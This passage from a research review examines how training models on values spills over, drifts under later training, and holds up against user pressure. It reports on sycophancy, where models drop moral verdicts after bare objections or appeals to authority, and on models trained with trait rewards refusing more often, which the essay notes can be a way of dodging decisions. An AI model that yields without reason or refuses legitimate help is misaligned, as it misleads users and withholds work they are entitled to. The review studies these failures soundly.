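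Words like "must" and "should" also became more common, partly because the answers got longer. "Because", "though" and "even if", which people use to explain a choice and admit what counts against it, became rarer. In this experiment, training on arguments about real conflicts made the tone firmer and removed some of the language used to weigh competing considerations.

The result comes from one small model that graded its own work, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. No people rated the trained model's arguments, and a better grader might have rewarded better arguments. Still, it is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that rewarding good arguments can change how a model sounds much more than how well it judges.

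The choice of dilemmas may have contributed, because they, like the clinical cases in ValuePrism, ruled out solutions such as shutting off the gas. The logic program also treated both duties as absolute and could not represent preventing serious harm as more important than keeping a promise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest giving each duty a weight, which would serve as the penalty for breaking it, so that the program can look for the action with the lowest total penalty, though someone would first have to supply the weights.

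## Experiments that train models on one value or a set of values

Training a model on one value usually changes others too, and Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured by how much in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. These side effects make it harder to supply weights for conflicting duties. For example, a developer who trains a model to be franker with the daughter may also change how much it respects her father's wishes.

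### What one value does to the rest

Liu and colleagues started from a published list of 211 principles in Anthropic's constitution and kept 66 values that a model could clearly follow or break in a single reply. Some of these values can conflict. For example, respecting users' autonomy means helping with their chosen approach after voicing concerns, but avoiding enabling self-destructive behaviour may mean declining to help.

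The researchers took four models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained separate copies on one value each. For 49 of the 66 values, they used preference training on 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response clearly followed the value better. In parallel experiments, they used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 generated examples per value. They then tested the copies on all 66 values, using 11,188 conflicts written with ConflictScope.

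Suppose a model's average score for supporting a value is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of training on value $v_1$ on value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

$G$ expresses a gain as a share of the possible improvement and a loss as a share of the original score. If training on frank feedback raises a model's score for respecting autonomy from 0.6 to 0.7, the model gains 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, so $G=0.25$. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, the model loses 0.15 of its original 0.6, so $G=-0.25$.

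Training on 49 values and testing on 66 gives 3,234 scores for each combination of model and training method. On average, training closed between 26% and 42% of the gap for the target value. For Qwen3 8B after preference training, the figure was 33% (0.33), and the other values moved by an average of 0.18 in either direction, more than half as much. The worst side effect removed 79% of the model's support for another value.

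Direct competition between values explains very little of this. Each value appeared in about 340 test conflicts, but it was paired with any particular other value in only five or six of them on average. Training on a value seems to change the model's replies much more broadly.

The size of the intended effect also doesn't indicate the size of the side effects. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) used prompts containing examples to strengthen the value of security in several models. The gain was 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.07 for GPT-4o mini, but their measure of how strongly the models' values moved together was 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.15 for GPT-4o mini.

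Liu and colleagues deliberately made their training one-sided. Their instructions for generating the fine-tuning examples made the chosen value the assistant's highest priority in every conflict, and their definitions left out balancing phrases such as "while still being compassionate". Each copy therefore learned from something like the friend who would move the father at once. The grid shows the effects of strengthening one value alone, and a model that learns from someone who cares about two values may turn out differently.

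### Why the wording of a value is a poor guide

Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one value helped the other. They used a program to compare the descriptions' meanings, and the correlation was 0.05. Predictions were considerably better when the program instead compared examples of replies that followed or broke each value.

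The best predictions came from the models' internal activity, with a correlation of 0.45. One of these methods gives each value a vector $p_v$ by subtracting averages, as Cho and colleagues did to find their moral direction, but with replies that support or oppose the value. The researchers then compare two values by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(p_u,p_v)=\frac{p_u\cdot p_v}{\|p_u\|\,\|p_v\|}.$$

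The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the spillover unexplained. Similarity between two values is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether training on honesty affects kindness more than the reverse. This limit isn't the main problem, because a perfect measure that shared it would have reached 0.89. The grids were fairly similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76, so a developer could learn something about a large model by testing a small one first.

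### Six values at a time

Liu and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to pluralism. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, with 2,000 preference pairs for each value. They defined the coherence of a set $T$ of $n$ values as the average similarity of its pairs:

$$C(T)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(p_i,p_j).$$

Six values make 15 pairs. The researchers drew the sets at random from four bands of coherence, so the experiment would include both high and low scores.

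To test how firmly each model held its values, the researchers placed misleading text in the conversation that went against one of those values. They then measured how often models that had followed the value without this text still followed it. Models trained on more coherent sets still followed the value more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers calculated coherence from the descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

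Conflicting values may make a model fragile, which would be a problem for training on pluralists, whose values conflict by definition. Liu and colleagues sorted 266 values from real conversations into four clusters, and values about emotional support mostly fell into a different cluster from values about intellectual honesty. Someone who has to reconcile candour with kindness may therefore have a set of values with low coherence.

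But values can have low coherence without conflicting, because their vectors can differ when they concern different things. For example, fixing only the bug that a programmer asked about has little to do with noticing signs of mental illness, and a model can nearly always do both. Coherence is also an average, so a conflict between two values may lower it only slightly. Suppose one pair in a set has a similarity of −0.2 and the other 14 pairs have 0.4. The set's coherence is 0.36, higher than that of a set in which every pair has a similarity of 0.2 and no two values point in opposite directions.

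The test didn't examine trade-offs within a set either, because every scenario put one value from the set against one outside it. If a model had learned both freedom and safety, for example, the test could show whether the model gave up freedom for political neutrality, but not how it chose between freedom and safety.

More importantly, the training data didn't show the models how to reconcile conflicting values. Each preference pair illustrated a single value, and the researchers combined six collections of pairs. The friend who would shut off the gas also holds two values, but he has a condition that determines when each one takes priority. A model trained on his reasoning might be more robust than one trained on freedom and safety separately, even if the two values' vectors stayed just as far apart, but nobody appears to have tested this.

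The result could also be explained by unrelated values each getting less training data. When the six values are alike, all 12,000 pairs train the model toward roughly the same behavior, but when they are unrelated, only about 2,000 pairs train each one. Liu and colleagues adjusted for how well each model followed its values before the misleading text, but two models can follow a value equally often even if one has learned it less thoroughly.

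*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for dilution. The researchers trained seven models on people's ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. Preference training on toxicity alone lowered the models' toxicity scores by 0.243, while training on both qualities lowered them by 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount either way. Training on emotional awareness alone also lowered toxicity by about 0.15, so adding a second goal can apparently weaken the effect on the first even when the two don't seem to conflict much.

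### Methods that remove the conflict

Engineers who train models on several values have mostly treated conflict between those values as interference to reduce. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) reports that combining models trained on separate values often weakens their performance on some of those values. It proposes keeping the changes that training makes to the model for each value as independent as possible. *MAPES* (2026) describes training each value in its own part of the model's parameters, then merging the parts.

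*VC-Soup* (2026) instead filters the training data, keeping examples that are consistent across several values. It then trains a model for each value on those examples and combines the models. This method beat the competing methods in the paper's tests, which suggests that conflicts in the data cause some of the interference. But it discards examples in which the values conflict, and a developer needs those to teach trade-offs. For example, it could discard advice to shut off the gas because that advice accepts some risk to the father for the sake of his freedom.

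*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a document telling a model to be both helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it, so training has to produce a hidden weighting of the two. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that ambiguous or incomplete specifications give models inconsistent training signals. On this account, conflicts in the data cause problems when the data doesn't explain how to handle them, and a pluralist's reasons might supply that explanation.

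### Side effects of good values

Training a model on a value that everyone approves of can still change it in unwanted ways. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) took four existing preference datasets and selected pairs in which only one response expressed a particular value. They did this for 15 values, including empathy, honesty and open-mindedness, as well as deception and violence for comparison. They trained eight versions of Olmo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo on each value. In their main tests, they also prompted the models to express that value.

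Models trained on one value often expressed related values too. Those trained on creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained on justice also expressed fairness. Training on positive values such as honesty and empathy made models refuse more harmful requests, while training on creativity made them refuse fewer, even fewer than models trained on deception or violence. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

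The trained models used more empathetic and validating language than the originals, whichever value they had learned. In the finished version of Mistral NeMo, training on open-mindedness, probably the closest of the 15 values to pluralism, produced the most empathetic language. A model like this might tell the daughter that her worries show how much she loves her father, then give the same advice it would have given before training. Arora and colleagues treat the extra validation as a sign of sycophancy, but they measured the models' language, not whether the models changed their advice to please users.

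Training on violence and training on empathy had the same side effect, which suggests that something common to all the training, such as the friendly tone of the datasets, was partly responsible. Arora and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals, so they can't separate the effect of a value from the effect of more training on chats. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that ordinary instruction training can greatly increase validation. SmolLM3, a small model, gave validating answers to 18.9% of open-ended questions before instruction training and 80.9% after it. Later preference training lowered the rate slightly. Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because Arora and colleagues also saw more validation in models that had already had it.

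*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) made a better comparison and found more mixed results. It used reinforcement learning to reward or discourage individual values, then compared the resulting models with a neutral version that agreed inappropriately with users 37.9% of the time. Of 20 values chosen for their links to sycophancy, 19 raised this rate when rewarded. Among 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. Rewarding self-expression produced more inappropriate agreement than discouraging it, while rewarding intellectual objectivity or realistic expectations produced less. Training on values doesn't have to make a model sycophantic, but developers should check the effect of each value separately.

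Warmth is a particular concern. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer made more factual errors, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief. Essays about ageing parents will often be warm, and a model that learns the warmth more readily than the reasoning may become more willing to accept the daughter's description of her father.

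Arora and colleagues also found that models picked up some values much more easily than others. Justice had about 3,600 training pairs and appeared in 50% of the texts the models later wrote, while curiosity had nearly 15,800 pairs and appeared in 14%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the test prompts asked for writing on political issues, where justice naturally comes up. Still, equal numbers of examples for two values may not make them equally strong. That matters when planning a training set because, in Tetlock's model, people reason hardest when two important values are about equal.

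The other result is that further training of the finished version of Mistral NeMo raised the average share of texts expressing the chosen value only from 2.8% to 4.5%. The prompt alone raised it to 42.9%, and both together raised it to 48.8%. *Value Drifts* reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, where supervised fine-tuning generally set the values and later preference training rarely changed them. A developer would therefore probably do better to introduce pluralists' reasoning early than to add it to a finished assistant.

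### Models trained on one person's mix of values

A model can also learn the values of a particular person. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 2 7B on 154 profiles, each containing ratings of how important Schwartz's ten values are. Real people who had answered the European Social Survey provided 140 of the profiles. The researchers first trained each copy to produce arguments that fitted its profile, then to predict how strongly it should agree with statements about values.

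The copies reproduced the profiles fairly well, but on average they gave toxic continuations to 30.9% of test prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 17.0% for the original model. The training arguments don't obviously explain the increase, because only five of more than 8,000 text samples looked even potentially toxic. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models were acting on the values they had learned, some of which are associated with harmful behaviour.

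This result is weaker evidence about pluralists than it first appears. Choi and colleagues chose the real people because their profiles most resembled 14 artificial extremes, such as caring only about power. The sample therefore leaned towards people with lopsided values, and probably had few who held two opposing values strongly and equally. The profiles also contain only ratings, so two people could give freedom and safety the same high score and still disagree about whether to move the father.

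### Disagreement between raters

Ali and colleagues' main experiment is easy to mistake for evidence about individual pluralism. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity, and each response had 3.1 raters on average. The raters disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of dealing with the disagreement:

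| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement as useful information rather than noise. Their results support using every rater's judgment, but averaging worked about as well as keeping all the ratings, and an average doesn't record whether people disagreed. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 3 and 5.

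The other methods also had disadvantages unrelated to pluralism. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the responses, so a model trained on those alone probably had much less to learn from.

Disagreement between raters also doesn't show that any of them felt a conflict. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but every rater might have been certain. Keeping all their ratings therefore doesn't show a model how someone who felt such a conflict would decide, and five ratings per person are too few to work out what rule any rater followed. The outcome measured was a toxicity score, which a model can improve without weighing one value against another.

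The same survey does contain some evidence of conflict within individuals. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Someone who finds a response both emotionally aware and biased has reasons for and against it. To learn how that person weighs those reasons, a developer would also need to know whether the person would accept the response and what would change their mind.

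## Tests of trained values under further training and adversarial pressure

Knowing what would change the answers of a model trained to imitate a person is as important as knowing what would change that person's mind. A developer who trains a model on pluralists' essays will usually go on to train it on coding, customer service and other tasks. Some of its users will then want a different answer from the one its reasons support. Most experiments so far tested models soon after their developers had trained the values in question.

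### Three kinds of pressure

Suppose a model has learned to advise families as the friend who would shut off the gas does. Whether it learned his rule or only his style should affect how it responds to later pressure:

| Pressure | If the model learned a rule | If the model learned a style |
|---|---|---|
| Later training for another goal, such as coding | The rule may fade, but reasons and decisions fade together | Decisions drift while the balanced tone stays |
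| Reward for a rival behaviour, such as agreeing with the user | Decisions change first where the reward opposes the rule | Decisions follow the reward everywhere, and the tone stays |
| Users who argue or push | A relevant fact changes the advice, and a bare objection doesn't | A bare objection works about as well as a relevant fact |

These are only tendencies. Rewarding a model for agreement does not push it to change its tone, because it can agree with the daughter in thoughtful, balanced prose. So if the model still writes that way after such training, that is little evidence that it still follows the rule.

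### Compassion training followed by helpfulness training

One experiment tests fairly directly how later training for another goal affects trained values, though those values concern animals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model already midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general assistant tasks, such as brainstorming and summarising, and another on 5,000 coding exercises. A judge model then scored both copies on questions about animals and on a broader test of moral reasoning under uncertainty.

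Compassion for animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after helpfulness training, while the coding copy scored 65.2%, not reliably different from the start. On the English questions of the broader test, the original model scored 58.0%. The two copies scored as follows:

| What the judge scored | After helpfulness training | After coding training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 46.4% | 71.9% |
| Being open about trade-offs | 24.0% | 69.6% |
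| Minimising harm | 43.6% | 87.3% |
| Epistemic humility | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Intellectual humility | 73.3% | 40.0% |

The copy trained on coding scored 25.5 points higher on the whole test than the copy trained for helpfulness. Helpfulness training lowered the original score by 11.6 points, and coding training raised it by the other 13.9.

These scores bear on the style hypothesis. The helpfulness copy was much worse at saying what a decision gives up, but better on intellectual humility, which Seawell and colleagues interpret as real hedging and acknowledgement of uncertainty. Developers of a pluralist model should worry about a model that gets worse at stating trade-offs but keeps its modest tone. However, the copy did worse on epistemic humility, so helpfulness training didn't improve the expression of uncertainty in general. Some of these scores rest on only a few questions, and the researchers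 treat them as descriptive.

A bigger problem is that the coding copy's 25.5-point lead shrank to 2.8 points on the same 67 English questions in a second run, which added questions in Malay and Hindi. A lead that small could easily be chance. Seawell and colleagues attribute most of the gap's disappearance in that run to Hindi, but the gap had nearly disappeared on the English questions alone. The result on moral reasoning therefore deserves little weight until somebody repeats it.

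The loss of compassion for animals is better supported. It appeared again in the repeat run, and in other languages the helpfulness copy scored 22.9%, compared with 48.6% for the coding copy. Reinforcement learning with a different helpfulness dataset gave a similar result, though the researchers used a different reward model for each kind of training. It is unclear whether the helpfulness copy lost a value or just got worse at answering questions. Two of its 20 sampled outputs were garbled, and its score on control questions fell from 56% to 22%. Training a third copy on another subject, such as mathematics, would show whether coding data does unusually little harm or this helpfulness data does unusually much.

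A high score on this test may not show that a model can decide between competing values. In one question, a space mission drilling on Jupiter's moon Europa would kill about 10,000 of the billions of microbes living there, and the user asks how much the size of the population should matter. The coding copy's answer scored 100%. In the shortened form the paper prints, it contrasts the worth of individuals with the overall good and calls for a balance, but never indicates how many deaths would be too many. A model that said only that there was no easy answer might also have done well. A fall in the score could therefore mean that a model stopped mentioning both sides, whether or not it ever had a rule for deciding between them.

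### When a model picks up its stances

The loss of compassion fits what *Value Drifts* reports about the stages of training. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' stances early and by a large amount. One of the two datasets, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The other dataset, Alpaca, contains synthetic tasks, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive but hardly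 more neutral.

Nobody had chosen either dataset for its position on immigration. A developer could therefore teach a model to weigh freedom against safety and then, with ordinary chats, teach it to say that every family sees these things differently. The order of the stages matters because the last examples in fine-tuning may set the model's default.

Later preference training barely changed the models' stances. The researchers attribute this to the data, because in two popular datasets the preferred and rejected responses take much the same positions and differ mainly in length, tone and wording. This is reassuring for a developer who has already taught a model to make good decisions, but it also means standard preference training mostly teaches style.

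The Google DeepMind experiment that rewarded moral arguments shows in more detail how a reward selects style. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked 101 features of the model's prose. Half of the features that changed in the same way in all three versions of the training were significantly associated with the reward, and 82% of these moved in the direction the reward favoured. The reward favoured words of obligation, such as "must" and "should", more than any other feature.

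To see whether preference training could change stances at all, the researchers behind *Value Drifts* took 9,453 prompts from the two popular preference datasets. For each prompt, they had another model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The outcome then depended on the algorithm:

- *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, left the Llama model's support for immigration almost unchanged, whichever side the data preferred.
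- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support by 0.53 when the data preferred support. When the data preferred opposition, it moved the model only part of the way.
- *Simple preference optimization* (SimPO), which largely stops pushing once the preferred response is ahead by a set margin, raised support by 0.15.

So values may survive ordinary preference training only because nothing in the data opposed them. The three labels also don't capture the difference that matters most for pluralism, because an answer that supports immigration under stated conditions and one that declines to take a view could both count as neutral.

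### Losing sight of the other side

Reward for a rival behaviour can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If two answers $a$ and $b$ differ in reward by $\Delta$, the ideal solution changes the odds between them to

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{\beta\Delta},$$

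where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model lets the father stay half of the time, and letting him stay earns 0.1 more reward. With $\beta=10$, the trained model lets him stay 73% of the time. With $\beta=50$, the figure is over 99%.

A reward that favours the same side in every case is dangerous, though near-certainty about a single case does no harm. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer studied this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), using everyday decisions that set one cultural value against its opposite, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. For each of six such pairs, they trained one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) to always favour one value and another copy to always favour its opposite.

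After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the examples, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training. The models then lost, more slowly, the ability to take the other side on request. They increasingly chose the trained side even when they were given the opposite principle and told to follow it. Preference training and reinforcement learning had similar effects.

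The researchers then tested whether the models were refusing the instruction or had stopped understanding it. They showed a model a principle and two answers, and asked which answer expressed the principle. In most cases where a model failed to follow the other side, it also failed this test. Losing this understanding makes a rule harder to apply than a change of default does. Someone who has become too cautious can still apply the gas rule if reminded, but a model can't apply it if it can no longer tell which option respects the father's independence.

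Some partly trained copies no longer picked the other side's option but could still argue for it in their own words, although more training weakened this ability too. This is a small example of the pattern the style hypothesis predicts, in which changes to a model's decisions come before changes to its prose. A more mundane explanation is that all the training used multiple-choice questions, so it may have affected that format first.

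Dierking and colleagues also found a simple fix. They fine-tuned the most affected Llama copies on questions about which answer expressed which principle, covering both sides. The models' ability to recognize either side and to follow it rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their trained default. Part of this gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of question. Still, the earlier training had apparently made the other view hard to access but had not erased it. Developers could mix recognition questions into later training as a precaution.

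Their other remedy sets a target for how often each view should appear and penalises the model for departing from it. In the ideal solution, the share of each view $s$ is a blend of its share $p(s)$ under ordinary reinforcement learning and its target share $q(s)$:

$$p^{*}(s)\propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}.$$

If reward alone would produce 99% "stay" and 1% "move", and the target is 60% and 40%, then $\alpha=0.5$ gives about 92% and 8%. This suits a model that has to represent a population, but not one that has to apply one person's compromise, because it controls only how often the model answers "stay", and the model could meet a 60% target by giving that answer for the wrong fathers.

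These tests each cover a single pair of opposed values, with training that favours only one of them. A developer who trained a model on pluralists would start from examples in which each value sometimes takes priority. Nobody appears to have tested whether starting from such examples slows the loss of trained values.

### Rewarding good conduct in hard cases

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen values, according to a large experiment at OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with synthetic conversations about difficult situations involving competing values, conflicting interests, uncertain facts or misleading requests. Each conversation came with criteria for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

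In one example, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. This would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. The model advises against updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. It suggests trying a solution that doesn't need new firmware, or else updating a few robots that are charging and stopping if any fail to restart.

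The researchers compared this model with one that had the same amount of computing and only ordinary data. The model with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness, by 9.1 percentage points on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines. Further comparisons rule out several simple explanations:

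| Change or check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same conversations, but reward for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations, against 7 with the trait rewards |
| No health or science conversations in the 5% | Similar gains on health evaluations |
| Only health conversations in the 5% | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| Only cases where neither model refused | Better on 19 of 20 evaluations |
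| Only evaluations built from real users' data | Better on 14 of 16, by 3.6 points on average |

The comparison with general helpfulness is the most useful of these because it shows that seeing hard cases wasn't enough; the model improved only when the reward depended on how it handled them. A small amount of helpfulness reward also did no measurable damage here, which limits what anyone can conclude from Seawell and colleagues. However, their model was far smaller and was fine-tuned only for helpfulness.

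Jagadeesh and colleagues then put pressure on the models with prompts that assigned a persona. The scores are averages over five evaluations of health and mental health advice:

| Persona in the prompt | Ordinary training | With trait rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives forbidden mental health advice | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

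The model with trait rewards lost much less under the harmful personas and gained about as much from the careful one. This selectivity is encouraging because a model that had merely become harder to influence would also have gained less from the careful persona.

The model trained with reinforcement learning also held up better when the researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on health fell by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.33 for the comparison model, and its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by 0.10, compared with 0.36. But the comparison model in this test had no reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that any long reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. In OpenAI's midtraining study, by contrast, the effects faded, and the later training contained nothing about values. Kutasov and colleagues found that an advantage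 from midtraining persisted when later rewards encouraged the same behavior, so continued reward for the values may explain the difference.

The model with trait rewards also refused more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where some refusals were appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. For a model that should help people with dilemmas, refusing is often a way to avoid the decision.

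It is harder to tell how much this model learned about weighing values against each other. The training situations contain real conflicts, but in the warehouse example the best answer under the criteria is the lowest-risk plan that would work. Many of the outside evaluations measure faults such as deception and cheating, which a more honest and cautious model would avoid even without a rule for trading one value against another. A tester could check for weighing by changing the purpose of the firmware update from brightening lights to fixing a fault that makes robots run into people. A model that weighs values should then accept more disruption to get the update out, while one that had learned only caution would recommend the same small trial.

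### Users who push without giving a reason

A user can pressure a model by objecting to its answer, without any access to its training. To measure the effect of an objection, a tester has to distinguish a model that gives in from one that never had a firm view. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a two-round test in which the model first commits to a judgment about an image and the tester then disagrees with it.

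Even this isn't quite enough, because some models change their answers whatever the user writes next. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, added a control for that. Their test items are short confessions, such as one by somebody who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in some runs and "acceptable" in others. The user then states the opposite opinion, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark. The measure of giving in is

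$$\text{capitulation}=P(\text{change after opposition})-P(\text{change after a neutral remark}).$$

At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B changed the verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Without this control, a tester would have mistaken all of those changes for yielding to pressure.

Huang and Cai ran the test on 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. In most lines, yielding appeared before the model had learned to act as an assistant. In Olmo 3 7B, it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 early in midtraining, when instruction examples entered the training data. Across the lines, later stages typically raised or lowered yielding by only about 0.11. In another study, preference training more than doubled sycophantic agreement in the same Olmo model, so the effect of later training evidently depends on the kind of yielding measured.

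Later training mostly determines which questions a model yields on. When a model had gone through preference training, its version from that stage closely predicted which questions the final version yielded on. Another model trained from the same base predicted this much less well, and the base model hardly predicted it at all. On the peanut cookies, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 when it was given an opposing opinion. A developer therefore can't assume that a good average score covers the dilemmas that matter, or that tests of an early version will find the final version's weak spots.

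The researchers supplied the first verdict, so these models weren't abandoning their own reasons. A model with a good rule should drop a bad verdict that someone else attributed to it. Testers should let a pluralist model decide for itself first and keep the neutral remark as a control.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tests whether models yield more readily when the user is right. Nine models answered factual and moral questions. The researchers then told them, without giving an argument, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. They divided the rate at which models corrected wrong answers by the rate of abandoning correct ones. This ratio averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones, so on moral questions the models followed good and bad advice about equally often.

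Kim and Flanigan call this a distinct failure of moral judgment, but their baseline suggests a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's 50.3% of the time, about what chance would produce. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, it can't distinguish helpful pushes from misleading ones, so a ratio near 1 is expected. The total amount of yielding is more informative. Strong claims without arguments changed about 37% of moral answers on average, though only 13 to 15% for GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason first increased yielding in both directions, while telling them to ignore other people's opinions reduced it in both. The models are old, so the percentages may be out of date.

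A user can also put pressure on a model just by telling the story from their own point of view. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models judged 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the judgment stayed the same after small changes to the text but flipped when the researchers changed the point of view, so a standard test of rewordings would have rated it stable. Some of the flips may be reasonable, because the way people tell a story can reveal something about them, but the daughter and her father should get the same advice if they report the same facts.

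De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a model can do well on one of the two kinds of stability and poorly on the other. With four worked examples in the prompt, their untrained model changed its decision in only 2.1% of cases when the options swapped places, far less often than the version with reinforcement learning. But it accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29.0% of posts, compared with 5.2% without the examples.

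### Users who argue

An argument is harder to classify than a bare objection, because a good one should sometimes succeed. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for a connection between how a model reasons and how easily somebody can talk it out of its answer. They had models reason about moral questions in four steps. Another model estimated how far each step relied on each of five ethical theories, including theories about duties, consequences and character. The researchers then chose 20 pieces of reasoning that kept to one main theory and 20 that switched, and tried three kinds of persuasion on each:

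| Persuasion | Changed after steady reasoning | Changed after switching |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing to consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Appealing to authority | 95% | 100% |
| Appealing to emotion | 70% | 85% |
| All three | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Overall, reasoning that switched was 1.29 times as likely as steady reasoning to give way. This would fit the weighing hypothesis if switching meant that a model had no settled rule, but the evidence is limited. It comes from 40 pieces of reasoning by two older models, and the statistical test treats the 120 attempts to change that reasoning as independent, although there were three attempts on each piece. The researchers also counted a change whenever the model reported one, even if it had only modified its position. Appeals to authority nearly always succeeded, whether the reasoning had been steady or had switched.

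The one large difference concerns consequences, which can be a good reason to change one's mind. If the daughter points out that the upstairs neighbours have a new baby, a model that takes this into account isn't necessarily weak. Huang and colleagues don't separate arguments that should persuade a model from those that shouldn't.

Switching between theories isn't in itself a sign of poor reasoning either. In another of their experiments, six models answered 60.8% of moral questions correctly when they reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory, but about 54% when they had to keep to one theory, with or without the steps. People gave almost identical coherence ratings to reasoning that switched theories and reasoning that kept to one. The friend's advice about the gas also switches. It respects the father's right to run his own risks, then considers what a fire would do to the neighbours.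 The advice is principled because of the condition that connects those two thoughts, and counting theories can't detect that condition.

A fairer test would borrow Kim and Flanigan's comparison but judge the model by the standard of the person whose reasoning it imitates. Before the test, the friend would list some facts that would change his advice and some that wouldn't. A tester playing the daughter would then raise these facts over several turns, mixed with pleading, flattery and claims that every doctor disagrees. Suppose one model changes its advice in 90% of cases after a fact that would change the friend's and in 10% after anything else, while another changes its advice in 50% of cases after either. If the two kinds of message are equally common, both models change their advice equally often, but only the first is following anything like the friend's rule.
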